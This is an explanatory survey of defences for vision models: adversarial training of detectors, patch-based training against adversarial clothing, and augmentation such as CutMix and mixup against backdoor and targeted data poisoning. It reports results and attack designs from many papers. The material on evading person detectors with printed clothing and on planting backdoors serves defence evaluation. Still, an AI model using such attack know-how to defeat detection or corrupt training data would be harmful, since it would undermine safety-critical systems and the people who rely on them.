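The paper's summary attributes the gains of 1.1, 3.8 and 1.3 to Det-AdvProp, although they come from the combination. The extra computing time doesn't explain the improvement. Ordinary training for three times as long raised the clean mAP of one detector, D3, from 46.8 to 47.0, while Det-AdvProp raised it to 47.6.

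All of these figures measure how well the detector generalises to new photographs, fog, noise and a different dataset. Chen and colleagues didn't attack the finished detectors, and they trained mostly at ε = 1, whereas tests usually use ε = 8. Such a detector might gain some resistance to tiny perturbations, but there is little reason to expect it to withstand PGD at ε = 8.

The paper also compares Det-AdvProp with an earlier form of adversarial training meant to resist attacks. At the same small budget, that method lowered D3's clean mAP from 46.8 to 45.3 but raised its mAP under distortion from 28.8 to 29.9. The right version of adversarial training may therefore depend on whether a team wants a more accurate detector or a more secure one.

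### Hardened detectors in two applications

In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv8 to find defects in photographs of laser welds. They kept 15% of their 5,000 images for testing. Their attack repeatedly changed an image to make the detector report no defects, because a missed defect is the most costly error in a factory. They then added random noise to the adversarial image, kept its original label and trained the detector again on the enlarged dataset.

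On clean images, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 0.84 with ordinary augmentation, 0.82 with adversarial examples and 0.86 with adversarial examples plus noise. The researchers then tested the detectors on images with simulated natural distortions at five levels of severity. At the highest level, the detector trained with ordinary augmentation scored 0.35. Adding adversarial examples raised this to 0.36, and adding noise to them raised it to 0.37.

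These gains are too small to show much. The detector with ordinary augmentation scored 0.85 at the mildest distortion, slightly higher than on clean images, so a difference of 0.01 may well be chance. The researchers did not test noise without adversarial examples, and noise could account for most of the improvement. The tests also did not include an attack, although the method uses one to build its training images.

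In *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, Canady, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on attacked images. They wanted detectors that could run on small devices near the camera, and tested on a Jetson TX2 board as well as a desktop computer. They used four published attacks, which make objects vanish, change their labels, add false objects or cause errors of any kind. They ran each attack at ε = 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

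In their first method, they divided the PASCAL VOC training images among the four attacks and added the attacked copies to the clean ones. In the second, they prepared 36 attacked versions of the training set, one for each combination of four attacks, three budgets and three victim detectors. Whenever the software loaded an image, it randomly picked the clean original or one of its attacked versions, so the training set stayed the same size.

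| Detector | Change in mAP on attacked images | Change in mAP on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, first method | Up to +17 points | Down by 1 to 3 points |
| YOLOv3, second method | More than +25 points in some cases | Slightly lower |
| Faster R-CNN, second method | About +10 to +15 points | Same or higher |
| YOLOv3-tiny, first method | +1 to +2 points | Down by 1 to 3 points |

YOLOv3-tiny, the detector best suited to a small device, gained the least. Canady and colleagues suggest that it has too few weights to benefit from the extra data. The Det-AdvProp experiments are consistent with this explanation, since stronger perturbations lowered the clean accuracy of the smaller EfficientDets. The cheapest cameras will be the hardest to protect if small models generally have too little capacity to learn both clean and attacked images.

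The gains probably overstate the protection. Canady and colleagues computed the training perturbations in advance, so the attacks didn't adapt to the detector during training. They also computed the test perturbations against a fixed set of detectors, apparently without attacking the hardened versions directly. The results therefore show resistance to perturbations made for another model. An attacker who obtained the hardened detector could compute new perturbations against it, and the paper gives no figure for that case.

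The detectors were also tested against Poltergeist, an attack not used in their training. It uses sound to disturb a camera's motion sensors, which blurs the picture. The hardened YOLOv3 reached at most 28.6% mAP, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary one. The hardened Faster R-CNN with the largest backbone averaged 7.7%, compared with 7.4% for the ordinary version, and both versions of YOLOv3-tiny scored zero.

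### Robust overfitting

After a certain point in adversarial training, the model keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means measuring accuracy on attacked held-out images during training and keeping the version of the model that scores best.

Early attempts to prevent overfitting with ordinary augmentation failed. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) report in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* that when earlier researchers added cutout or mixup to adversarial training, robust accuracy fell more slowly after its peak, but the peak was no higher than with early stopping alone.

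The missing ingredient was weight averaging. Alongside the model in training, the software keeps a second copy whose weights are a running average:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta.$$

At τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Averaging smooths out the differences between successive versions of the model, but it can't help much if all the recent versions have already overfitted. Augmentation delays the overfitting, so there are more good versions to average.

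In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, cutout still led to robust overfitting, but CutMix did not. With CutMix, the averaged model's robust accuracy rose throughout training and peaked well above its level with other augmentations. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a later paper on the same approach, reports a gain of 2.87 points over an earlier result of 57.20%, without external images.

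CutMix can help in adversarial training even though it has been found to make a model easier to attack when used alone. In adversarial training, the model learns from the perturbations to resist attacks, so CutMix only has to add enough variety to keep it from memorising the training set.

Generated images supply far more variety. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million images from a diffusion model. They varied the share of generated images in the training mix and attacked each model with 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

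| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The model trained entirely on generated images did much better than the one trained entirely on real ones, probably because the real set has only 50,000 images. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested generated images in ordinary training, the images lowered clean accuracy and left robustness about the same. Generated images therefore seem to help against attacks only when combined with adversarial training.

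With this much data, Wu and colleagues could train for a long time without early stopping. They used TRADES, which adds up the loss on the clean image and a penalty, weighted by β, for changing the answer under attack:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x,\theta),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x,\theta)\,\|\,F(x+\delta,\theta)\big).$$

KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. Increasing β normally makes a model more robust but less accurate on clean images. For these models, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered accuracy both on clean images, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and under AutoAttack, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

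Training the smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%. A larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Its training ran at about three weight updates per second on a cluster of Google's TPU chips, hardware that few teams have. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, the run took around 43 hours, even though the model only sorts 32-pixel images into ten classes.

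Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects hardened models and their results under the same attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of these models, published up to 2024. The most robust on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network. It had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still misclassified about a quarter of attacked images. Its robust accuracy was about 15 points higher than the 2021 result with augmentation and weight averaging, which used no external images.

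### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a hardened model's clean accuracy but not an ordinary model's. Bunzel provides this comparison by matching each RobustBench model with an ordinary model, and 90 of these pairs have exactly the same architecture. The first two percentages in the table average all the models in each test, while the last column uses only the exact matches.

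| Test and attack budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

For ImageNet, Bunzel compares the hardened models with ordinary models trained by their original recipes. Newer recipes give the same architectures higher accuracy, so the drop in accuracy is probably larger when the hardened models are compared with well-trained modern ones. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% accuracy on clean images, while the best ordinary model of any architecture scores 91.0%.

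Whether the loss is worth it depends on how often attacks happen and how much each error costs. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong. The average hardened model loses 8.52 points on clean images and gains 46.69 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than

$$\frac{8.52}{8.52+46.69}\approx 15\%$$

of the images. Very few cameras face attacks that often. The argument for hardening a road-sign classifier has to be that an attacker will pick the images where an error does most harm, such as a stop sign at a busy junction. Even then, the extra mistakes on clean images need checking, because some of them may also involve stop signs.

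Combining a hardened classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which does this, comes within 4.27 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the smallest gap of any entry in the ℓ∞ test. More training data also helps; it raised the transformer's clean accuracy from 77% to 94%.

### Attacks outside the training set

An attacker can use image transformations such as blur instead of small pixel changes. *Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, 2021) tested 24 transformations in five groups: geometric changes, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. For each test image, the attacker tried 50 random settings of one transformation and kept the most damaging. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation got 68.4% of clean images right, but its accuracy under attack averaged 21.4% across the 24 transformations.

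The defence applied one randomly chosen transformation, at a random strength, to each image in each training step. This raised average accuracy under attack to 50.0% and clean accuracy to 71.8%. Sehwag and colleagues describe their method as a form of adversarial training, but it doesn't search for the worst case, so it is ordinary augmentation. In a smaller test, training on the worst of ten random settings gave similar robustness but took six times as much computation.

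Random augmentation works here because each transformation has only a few parameters. A rotation of up to 30 degrees either way has one parameter, and 100 random rotations of an image will cover most of the range. The attack is also a random search, so if 5% of the settings fool the model, 50 tries will find one of them 92% of the time. If augmentation reduces that share to 1%, the attack succeeds 39% of the time. Random copies can't cover pixel perturbations in the same way, because every colour value is a separate parameter.

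The 50.0% is an average over attackers who each use a single transformation. An attacker who could try all 24 on every image and keep the most harmful result would do more damage. Clouds, fog and coarse noise were among the most effective attacks even after the defence.

On ImageNet, training on one transformation raised accuracy against other attacks in the same group by 6 to 20 points, depending on the group, but lowered accuracy against attacks from different groups by an average of 0.25 points. Training on noise, for example, made the model more vulnerable to changes in brightness and contrast.

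None of the transformations made the model robust to pixel perturbations. A smaller network, trained with all of them on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had 0% robust accuracy against pixel perturbations at ε = 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added pixel perturbations to the training, that accuracy rose to 64%, and robustness to the transformations fell by only 1% to 5%. A defender can therefore train against several kinds of attack at once, but has to know which ones to include.

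MultiRobustBench, a broader test that *Auto-ART* summarises, evaluated 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Judged by their worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A model's score on RobustBench, where every test limits the attacker to one norm and one budget, is therefore a poor guide to its robustness when the attacker can choose the method.

Training on small perturbations also gives detectors only weak protection against patches. In *PBCAT* (2025), an FCOS detector trained on both patches and small perturbations reached an average precision of 58.0% under a patch attack. This was 28.1 points higher than the same detector trained only on small perturbations across the whole image.

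## Training detectors against patches and printed textures

A printed pattern can change only part of a picture, but it can change that part a great deal. In the stop-sign example, changing each of 150,528 colour values by 8 moved a linear score by about 1,200 points. A patch covering 5% of the same picture could move the score by about 960 points if it changed each value it covered by half the full range. With the same change per value, clothing covering a fifth of the picture could move it by about 3,800. Training on faint changes teaches a model to disregard faint cues, so it may not protect against the strong cue a printed patch can supply.

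Printing also makes the attacker's job harder. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) notes that existing attacks often work poorly when the lighting, viewing angle or surroundings change. Attackers optimise the pattern over random transformations, and they also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels.

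Tests of defences for person detectors often use the same three attacks. AdvPatch is a square pattern on the front of the body. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across a whole outfit. AdvCaT also covers the outfit but uses only camouflage shapes and colours.

Covering more of the body makes an attack much stronger. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) dressed a simulated person in various patterns and ran the YOLOv5 detector on the images. A single AdvPatch square hid the person in 12.6% of images, about the same as random camouflage (12.8%). The same square repeated over the whole outfit hid the person in 62.1%, and clothing the researchers designed themselves did so in 97.5%. Their design's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage scored 32.2% at 9 metres, so some of the misses at that range probably happened only because the person appeared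 small.

### What erased areas and pasted objects can teach

Random erasing, like cutout, helps a model recognise partly hidden objects. When Zhong and colleagues covered increasingly large parts of CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell quickly for a model with ordinary training but slowly for one trained with random erasing. Pasting umbrellas, bags or posters over people in the training images would also expose the detector to unrelated edges and colours inside the bounding box.

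Neither method chooses content that misleads the model, and most of an attack's effect comes from that content. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52% on rendered people whose clothes had a random texture, and 0.03% when the texture was optimised. The detector could already cope with random patterns, so training on more of them would have given it few errors to learn from.

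Training on partly hidden images is more useful when another program finds the patch and covers it, since the model must then recognise an object with a piece missing. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), which covers parts of the image, found that such training lowered accuracy on uncovered images by at most 0.3 points on three small datasets. *RADAP* (2023) trains face recognition models in a similar way, but varies the shape of the erased area because real patches aren't all rectangles.

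### Training on optimised rectangles

Early work on classifiers showed that adversarial training with faint perturbations transfers poorly to physical attacks. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested this training against adversarial eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of a face image. The most robust face recogniser stayed below 40% accuracy under strong attacks, and its accuracy on clean images had dropped by about 20 percentage points. On 40 stop signs with simulated stickers, the best adversarially trained model stayed below 50% accuracy under the stronger attacks.

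A larger attacked area makes the mismatch worse. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which the attacker could repaint a square window. As the window grew from 5 to 11 pixels wide, still only 12% of the image, two standard forms of adversarial training ended up no better than ordinary training.

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik addressed this by training on the kind of change a physical attacker makes. For each image, they pick a damaging position for a rectangle, optimise the pixels inside it, and train the classifier on the result. This worked much better against the glasses and stickers, but *FACESEC* (2021) found that it failed against an adversarial face mask. Training on one shape of attack may therefore leave a model vulnerable to another.

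The method also takes a lot of computation for detectors, because an image can contain many objects. If, for each of n objects, the software tries t positions and then takes k attack steps, each weight update needs n × (t + k) passes through the network. With five people, ten positions and ten steps, that is 100 passes.

### How PBCAT builds a training image

*PBCAT* (the name stands for patch-based composite adversarial training) aims to protect a detector against both patches and clothing at a much lower cost. It starts from the usual adversarial training loop but adds a mask M, which is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere:

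$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_p\odot M\|_\infty\le\beta}\ \mathcal{L}_{det}\big(F(x+\delta_p\odot M,\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here δ_p is the patch perturbation and β is its budget, which is much larger than the budget for a faint change. The researchers set β to 64/255 for Faster R-CNN. Their training patches are still milder than a real printed patch, which can replace a pixel's colour completely.

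The software builds each image as follows:

1. It gives every labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so that the detector also keeps learning from objects without one.
2. It picks a random position for the patch, most often near the middle of the object's box. The patch is a square whose side is about 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
3. It divides the square into 8 × 8 sub-patches.
4. It averages the size of the loss gradient within each sub-patch and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages. Changes there should affect the detector's error most.
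5. It adds a second perturbation, δ_g, which covers the whole image but changes no value by more than 4/255.

The total change is therefore

$$\delta=\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

If a pedestrian's box measures 60 by 160 pixels, its diagonal is 171 pixels and the patch is about 48 pixels wide. Each sub-patch is 6 pixels wide, and the 32 that remain cover about 12% of the box.

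If every patch sat at the centre of its box, the detector could learn to find the patch and draw a box around it without using the person's appearance. It would then do well in training but badly on people without a patch. Placing the patch at a random position helps prevent this, though some of the shortcut may remain because the patch's size still depends on the box's diagonal.

The researchers added the full-image perturbation because clothing attacks cover far more of a person than the training patches do. They could not just enlarge the patches, because a large patch with few limits can destroy most of the information about the object underneath. A faint perturbation covers the whole image and leaves the object recognisable.

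#### Reusing gradients

PBCAT avoids the extra passes that ordinary adversarial training needs by using FreeAT, an earlier method that computes gradients for both the model's weights and the image's pixels in one backward pass. These gradients are used to improve the model and strengthen the perturbation at the same time.

FreeAT trains on the same batch several times in a row (eight in PBCAT) and carries the perturbation over from one step to the next. With eight repeats, it divides the number of epochs by eight to keep the total number of passes the same, so a 48-epoch schedule becomes six epochs. The drawback is that each perturbation is slightly out of date, because it predates the latest weight update.

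*PBCAT* describes its method as needing compute comparable to standard training, but it gives timings only for adversarial training. On eight graphics cards, Faster R-CNN took 44 hours to train with PBCAT and 34 hours with full-image perturbations alone. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, took 48 and 32 hours. Training also started from an image network that others had already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and these hours don't include that work.

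### Results under adaptive attack

The researchers trained their detectors on COCO's 118,287 training images, which show 80 kinds of object, and tested them mainly on people. They applied AdvPatch to photographs from the Inria pedestrian dataset. For AdvTexture and AdvCaT, they dressed a 3D figure in the adversarial clothes and rendered it over photographs of 506 scenes, using 376 to optimise the texture and 130 to test it. They computed each attack against the defended detector itself. The table gives AP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

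| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full-image perturbations | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Full-image perturbations | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
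| DN-DETR | Full-image perturbations | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

With Faster R-CNN, PBCAT beat the best earlier defence, full-image adversarial training, by 29.7 points against AdvTexture. Ten defences that don't use adversarial training, such as those that filter the image or the network's internal values, scored 6% or less against both types of clothing. On clean images, AP on Inria fell from 96.2% with ordinary training to 95.4% with PBCAT, while AP on the rendered people rose from 86.4% to 92.5%.

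PBCAT's results on the other two detectors are more mixed. On FCOS under AdvPatch, PBCAT scored 28.1 points higher than full-image training but only 4.1 points higher than the ordinary detector, because full-image training had made FCOS easier to fool with a patch. DN-DETR trained with PBCAT scored only 16.8% under AdvTexture, so success on one architecture doesn't guarantee success on another.

The PBCAT researchers didn't test any YOLO detector, because they had no adversarially pretrained network of the right design. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, trained a YOLOv8 on full-image perturbations after replacing its usual backbone, which had lost too much clean accuracy. Even with the replacement, its clean AP on Inria was 66.25%, compared with 95.96% for a Faster R-CNN trained in the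 same way. A team that uses YOLO may therefore lose much more clean accuracy with this kind of protection than PBCAT's figures suggest.

#### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also trained Faster R-CNN with parts of PBCAT missing or changed:

| Training images | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole square patches and full-image perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
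| Random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection, even against patches, and the detector scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. Adding the full-image perturbation doubled its AP under AdvPatch, but the combination did worse against both kinds of clothing than full-image training alone. Choosing sub-patches by gradient raised the results against clothing above those of full-image training alone.

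Doubling the side length of the training patch cut AP from 50.8% to 24.6% under AdvTexture and from 78.3% to 63.4% under AdvPatch. These versions used 16 sub-patches instead of 64. Larger patches are therefore a poor substitute for training on clothing.

The results depend heavily on the share of sub-patches kept. Keeping 70% instead of 50% lowered AP under AdvTexture from 60.2% to 19.0%, and keeping 30% lowered it to 43.7%. The headline result uses the setting that scored best under AdvTexture, so it may be somewhat optimistic. The paper gives two scores for that setting, 60.2% in its main comparison and 63.3% in its ablation study. This three-point difference doesn't undermine the main finding, but it suggests that other small differences in score may not be meaningful.

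### Photographed and simulated test scenes

When researchers paste a patch onto a finished photograph, it can look wrong in ways that help or hurt a defence. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, show a pasted patch that stays bright on a shaded pavement. Correcting its colours before pasting makes it look more natural. Their tool instead applies the pattern to an object inside CARLA, a driving simulator, so the simulated shadows and reflections affect the patch as they do everything else in the scene.

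A simulator also makes it easy to repeat a scene with one thing changed. Liu and colleagues tried a defence that removes a patch by masking out the background. It worked while the camera was still but largely failed when the camera moved slightly. Another defence, trained on low-resolution images, found the patch in a low-resolution scene but marked the wrong places in a high-resolution one.

Armory, a toolkit for testing defences, includes three relevant image sets, which Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* describes:

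| Test set | Contents | Development / test | New patch for each defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Photographs of printed patches | 138 / 873 images | No |
| D-APRICOT | Scenes with a green screen, each from three camera angles | 81 / 324 scenes | Yes |
| CARLA object detection | Simulated street scenes with a green screen | 31 / 30 images | Yes |

APRICOT's patches were printed and photographed, but they are fixed, so nobody can adapt them to the defence under test. Liu and colleagues add that some of the patches don't work against every model and that some objects in the photographs have no labels. A green screen makes adaptation possible by marking where the attacker can insert a new pattern computed against the defended detector, but that pattern is never printed.

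The CARLA test set is small, and its green screens cover at most 1% of the image. It can test whether a detector withstands a distant sign or poster, but not a whole adversarial outfit close to the camera. PBCAT uses none of these three sets. Its rendered figures resemble adversarial clothing more closely and allow adaptive attacks, though only in digital images.

### Tests with printed clothes

*PBCAT* argues that digital tests are sufficient because printing errors and changes in light weaken a real-world attack. It also reports that the PBCAT-trained Faster R-CNN detected people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing in most frames of four videos, shot indoors and outdoors, but it gives no figures.

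Such videos are an easy test for any adversarially trained detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues took 192 frames per attack from recordings of the same two kinds of clothing, which the attackers had optimised against an undefended Faster R-CNN. That detector's AP was 0.23% for AdvTexture and 5.94% for AdvCaT. Full-image adversarial training, the older method, raised it to 99.01% and 100%, which leaves almost no room for the test to show whether PBCAT is better.

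Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a harder test by printing clothes optimised against defended detectors. Two actors wore them and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no sufficiently confident "person" box with an IoU above 0.5. These are the success rates against a Faster R-CNN with full-image adversarial training:

| Detector the clothes were made to fool | Attack success rate |
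|---|---|
| Undefended Faster R-CNN | 5.47% |
| The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN itself | 76.56% |
| Three models at once, including both of the above | 64.84% |

The outfit optimised against three models also succeeded at least 69% of the time against each of eight other defences. When the wearer faced the camera, it succeeded against every defence in more than 80% of frames. These figures overstate how often the detector missed the wearer completely, because a frame also counts as a success if the detector boxes only half of the person.

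The study also gives reason to doubt that digital results predict physical ones. Of the nine defences tested against the same outfit, Jedi had the highest AP in the digital test but ranked fifth with the printed clothes, which still evaded detection in 87.5% of frames when Jedi was used. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suspect that Jedi did well in the digital test because the rendered images were less realistic.

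PBCAT was not among the nine defences, and it has not been tested against this kind of texture, even digitally. Zhang, Hu and colleagues let the optimiser choose every pixel of the clothing, without requiring a repeating pattern or camouflage colours. In their digital test, the resulting texture cut the AP of the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to 5.97%. In PBCAT's tests, a Faster R-CNN from the same earlier work had an AP of 30.5% under AdvTexture and 39.6% under AdvCaT. PBCAT's 60.2% could therefore fall far under a less restricted attack.

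Work from 2026 improved both defences and attacks but didn't settle the question. Zhang, Chang and colleagues combined full-image adversarial training with a filter that blurs suspicious areas, and reported 70.08% under AdvTexture and 54.64% under AdvCaT in adaptive digital tests. They didn't test the combination against printed clothes. Wang, Long and colleagues printed clothes that hid the wearer more than 90% of the time from most angles, but they targeted undefended detectors. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses "physical" to describe the threat, but applies all its patches digitally.

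## Ordinary augmentation against poisoned training data

Ordinary augmentation is more likely to work against poisoned images than against adversarial examples, because poisoned images take effect only through training, and the defender controls how training alters every image. An adversarial example such as a printed patch acts on a model that has already been trained. CutMix in particular can make a simple backdoor fail most of the time without lowering clean accuracy. The protection is much weaker against an attacker who prepares for the augmentation.

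Augmentation can damage the planted trigger, for example by pasting something over it, and mixing images dilutes the label the attacker relies on. A targeted attack has no trigger to damage, but it is vulnerable because it must make the model misread one particular photograph while similar photographs keep their correct labels. Borgnia and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, because the boundary between two classes has to bend around a single image. Mixup fills the space between training images with blends, so a small, isolated bulge in the boundary conflicts with many training examples.

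Blending training images dilutes the poison but doesn't remove it. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, about 2% of two-way blends and 3.9% of four-way blends contain at least one of them. Each poisoned image contributes on average half of a two-way blend and a quarter of a four-way blend, so the model trains on the poison more often but in a fainter form.

### A patch backdoor on CIFAR-10

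Borgnia and colleagues (2020) pasted a 4 × 4 patch onto training images of one class and left the labels correct. They trained a ResNet-18, put the same patch on test images from another class, and counted how many the model assigned to the poisoned class. They averaged only four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 20 runs per setting. The table gives the attack success rates from both papers.

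| Training | Whole class poisoned, 2020 | Whole class poisoned, 2021 | 10% of class poisoned, 2020 | 10% of class poisoned, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 100% | 98.3% | 57% | 45.6% |
| Mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 42% | 23.9% |
| CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 23% | 7.0% |

The larger experiment confirms the ranking. Mixup helps when a tenth of the class carries the patch but has no effect when the whole class carries it. CutMix helps in both cases.

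The 2020 paper also reports that CutMix raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. This gain only recovers accuracy lost to the poison. When every training image of a class carries the patch, the model can learn the patch instead of the class, and it then fails on ordinary images of that class. Failing on one class out of ten would lower accuracy from 94% to about 85%, the model's score without CutMix. When only 10% of the class was poisoned, CutMix raised clean accuracy from 94% to 95%.

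*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested manifold mixup on photographs of flowers, against an attack that added a black square to images from other classes and relabelled them as the target class. Over 50 runs, manifold mixup had little effect on the attack. A training penalty that pulls images of the same class together inside the network cut the attack's average success rate from 82% to 51%. Further training on a small clean dataset was more effective.

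### How often CutMix hits a trigger in the corner

The obvious explanation for CutMix's success is that the pasted rectangle covers the trigger. For a 4 × 4 trigger in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, this happens too rarely. The rectangle has a side of $s = 32\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, and its centre can fall anywhere in the image. It touches the trigger if the centre lies within 4 + s/2 pixels of the corner in both directions, so

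$$P(\text{touch}) = \left(\frac{4+s/2}{32}\right)^2.$$

At λ = 0.75 the side is 16 pixels, and the probability is (12/32)², or about 14%. When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, writing u = 1 − λ gives an average of

$$\int_0^1\left(\frac18+\frac{\sqrt{u}}{2}\right)^2du=\frac1{64}+\frac1{12}+\frac18\approx 22\%.$$

The trigger therefore survives untouched in about 78% of the composites built on a poisoned image.

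Label dilution doesn't explain the rest either. In those 78%, the poisoned class keeps about 54% of the label on average. Mixup dilutes the label slightly more, to an average of 50%, yet the whole-class attack still had a 100% success rate.

A better explanation is that CutMix separates the trigger from the class. When a whole class is poisoned, mixup fades the patch and the label together, so a full-strength patch still predicts the poisoned class with certainty. Under CutMix, a full-strength patch can come with almost any share of the label. Poisoned images are also pasted into other images, and in 78% of those composites the pasted rectangle doesn't touch the patch's corner. For example, the model may train on part of a truck with part of the "truck" label and no patch, so it has to learn what trucks look like. *DP-InstaHide* gives a similar explanation, which also accounts for the recovery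 in clean accuracy.

The corner calculation doesn't describe the 2021 experiment exactly, because that experiment placed the patch at random in each image, which raises the chance of contact at λ = 0.75 to about 31%. The calculation is a much better fit for a test in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), which put a 4 × 4 trigger in the lower right corner of 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used CutMix with a fixed 16 × 16 rectangle. CutMix cut the success rate of a noisy checkerboard trigger from 69.89% to 25.80%, and that of a tiny Firefox logo from 79.68% to 25.62%. Clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

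The rectangle touched the trigger in at most 14% of those composites, or about 6% if the rectangle had to lie wholly inside the image. When the poisoned image formed the background, it kept three quarters of the label. Neither covering the trigger nor diluting the label seems enough to cut the success rate by two thirds.

The rectangle's content also matters. Geiping and colleagues also pasted rectangles of random noise onto the training images. These worked about as well as CutMix against the checkerboard (29.77%) but left the logo at 66.06%. Optimising the rectangle's content to imitate an attack took about six hours instead of 17 minutes and gave almost no protection against the logo.

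*DP-InstaHide* found that CutMix also worked against two subtler backdoors. A hidden-trigger attack leaves the trigger out of the training images and alters them so that they produce internal network values similar to those of images with the trigger. Its success rate fell from 60% to 20% with mixup and 10% with CutMix. The success rate of a clean-label backdoor fell from 65% to 25% with mixup and 15% with CutMix. None of these backdoor tests is reported to include an attacker who designed the trigger with CutMix in mind.

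### Targeted poisoning and the attacker who adapts

For targeted poisoning, Borgnia and colleagues used a basic and an adaptive version of the Witches' Brew attack, which changed 1% of the training images by up to 16/255 per colour value. In each run, the attacker tried to make a newly trained model give one chosen image a specific wrong label.

MaxUp, the last method in the table, makes several augmented copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Here it chose among four cutouts.

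| Training | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The defences rank differently here than in the backdoor results. Four-way mixup stops almost all attacks when the attacker doesn't know about it, but more than half of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, succeed. Only MaxUp keeps the adaptive attack's success rate well below 50%. Like adversarial training, it picks the most harmful of several changes, but it chooses from only four random options.

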